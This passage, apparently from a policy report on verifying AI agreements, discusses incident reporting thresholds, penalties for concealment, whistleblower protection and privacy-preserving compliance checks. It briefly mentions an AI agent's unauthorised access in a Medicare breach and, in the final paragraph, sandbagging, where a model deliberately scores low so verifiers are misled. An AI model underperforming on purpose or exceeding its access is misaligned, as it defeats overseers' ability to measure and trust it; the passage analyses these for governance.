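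Incident reporting reveals less about a developer's methods, but how much governments learn depends on which incidents must be reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the United States and China would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would probably fall below that threshold. If the rule covered any unauthorised access, the developer would have to report the breach. Governments would then have a warning before an agent did something worse, but they would also learn more about what the developer's agents could do.

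Developers also need a reason to report incidents. If a developer loses 1 by reporting an incident and 3 by being caught hiding it, it is better off reporting only when the chance of being caught is above one third. Services Australia does not seem to have noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI wrote to it, so the chance in such cases may be much lower. Raising the penalty for concealment to 10 lowers the threshold to one tenth. Penalising the incident itself raises the threshold, and might also discourage the kind of search through old records that uncovered the Medicare breach.

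Staff can reveal what a developer has decided to hide. Iraq's secrets came out through a family quarrel, which an agreement cannot plan for, but legal protection could make staff more likely to report violations. In the earlier example, there was only a 5% chance that at least one of 50 people would report a violation. If protection from dismissal and lawsuits raised each person's chance of reporting from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 39%, so protection could help even in a small, secret project. It also matters which disclosures the law protects. A confidential report to an inspector can expose a breach without telling rivals how the model works, while a leak to the press may reveal both.

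Privacy-preserving computation would come closest to revealing only whether a developer had complied. Each side would first examine the hardware and software of a special data centre until both trusted it. A developer would then submit protected records or a model, and the data centre would run an agreed check and release only the result, such as whether a training run had stayed below the cap. Harack and colleagues consider this workable for rules on data centres, even when the work inside them is secret.

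Even yes-or-no answers reveal some information about a model. If a rival could ask whether it scored above 50 out of 100, then above 75 and so on, seven questions could pin down its score to within a point. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. They would also need to know that the developer had submitted its real records and its best model. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, where a system deliberately does worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems of testing. If a model did this, the trusted data centre would accurately report a score that understated the model's abilities, and everyone would believe it.
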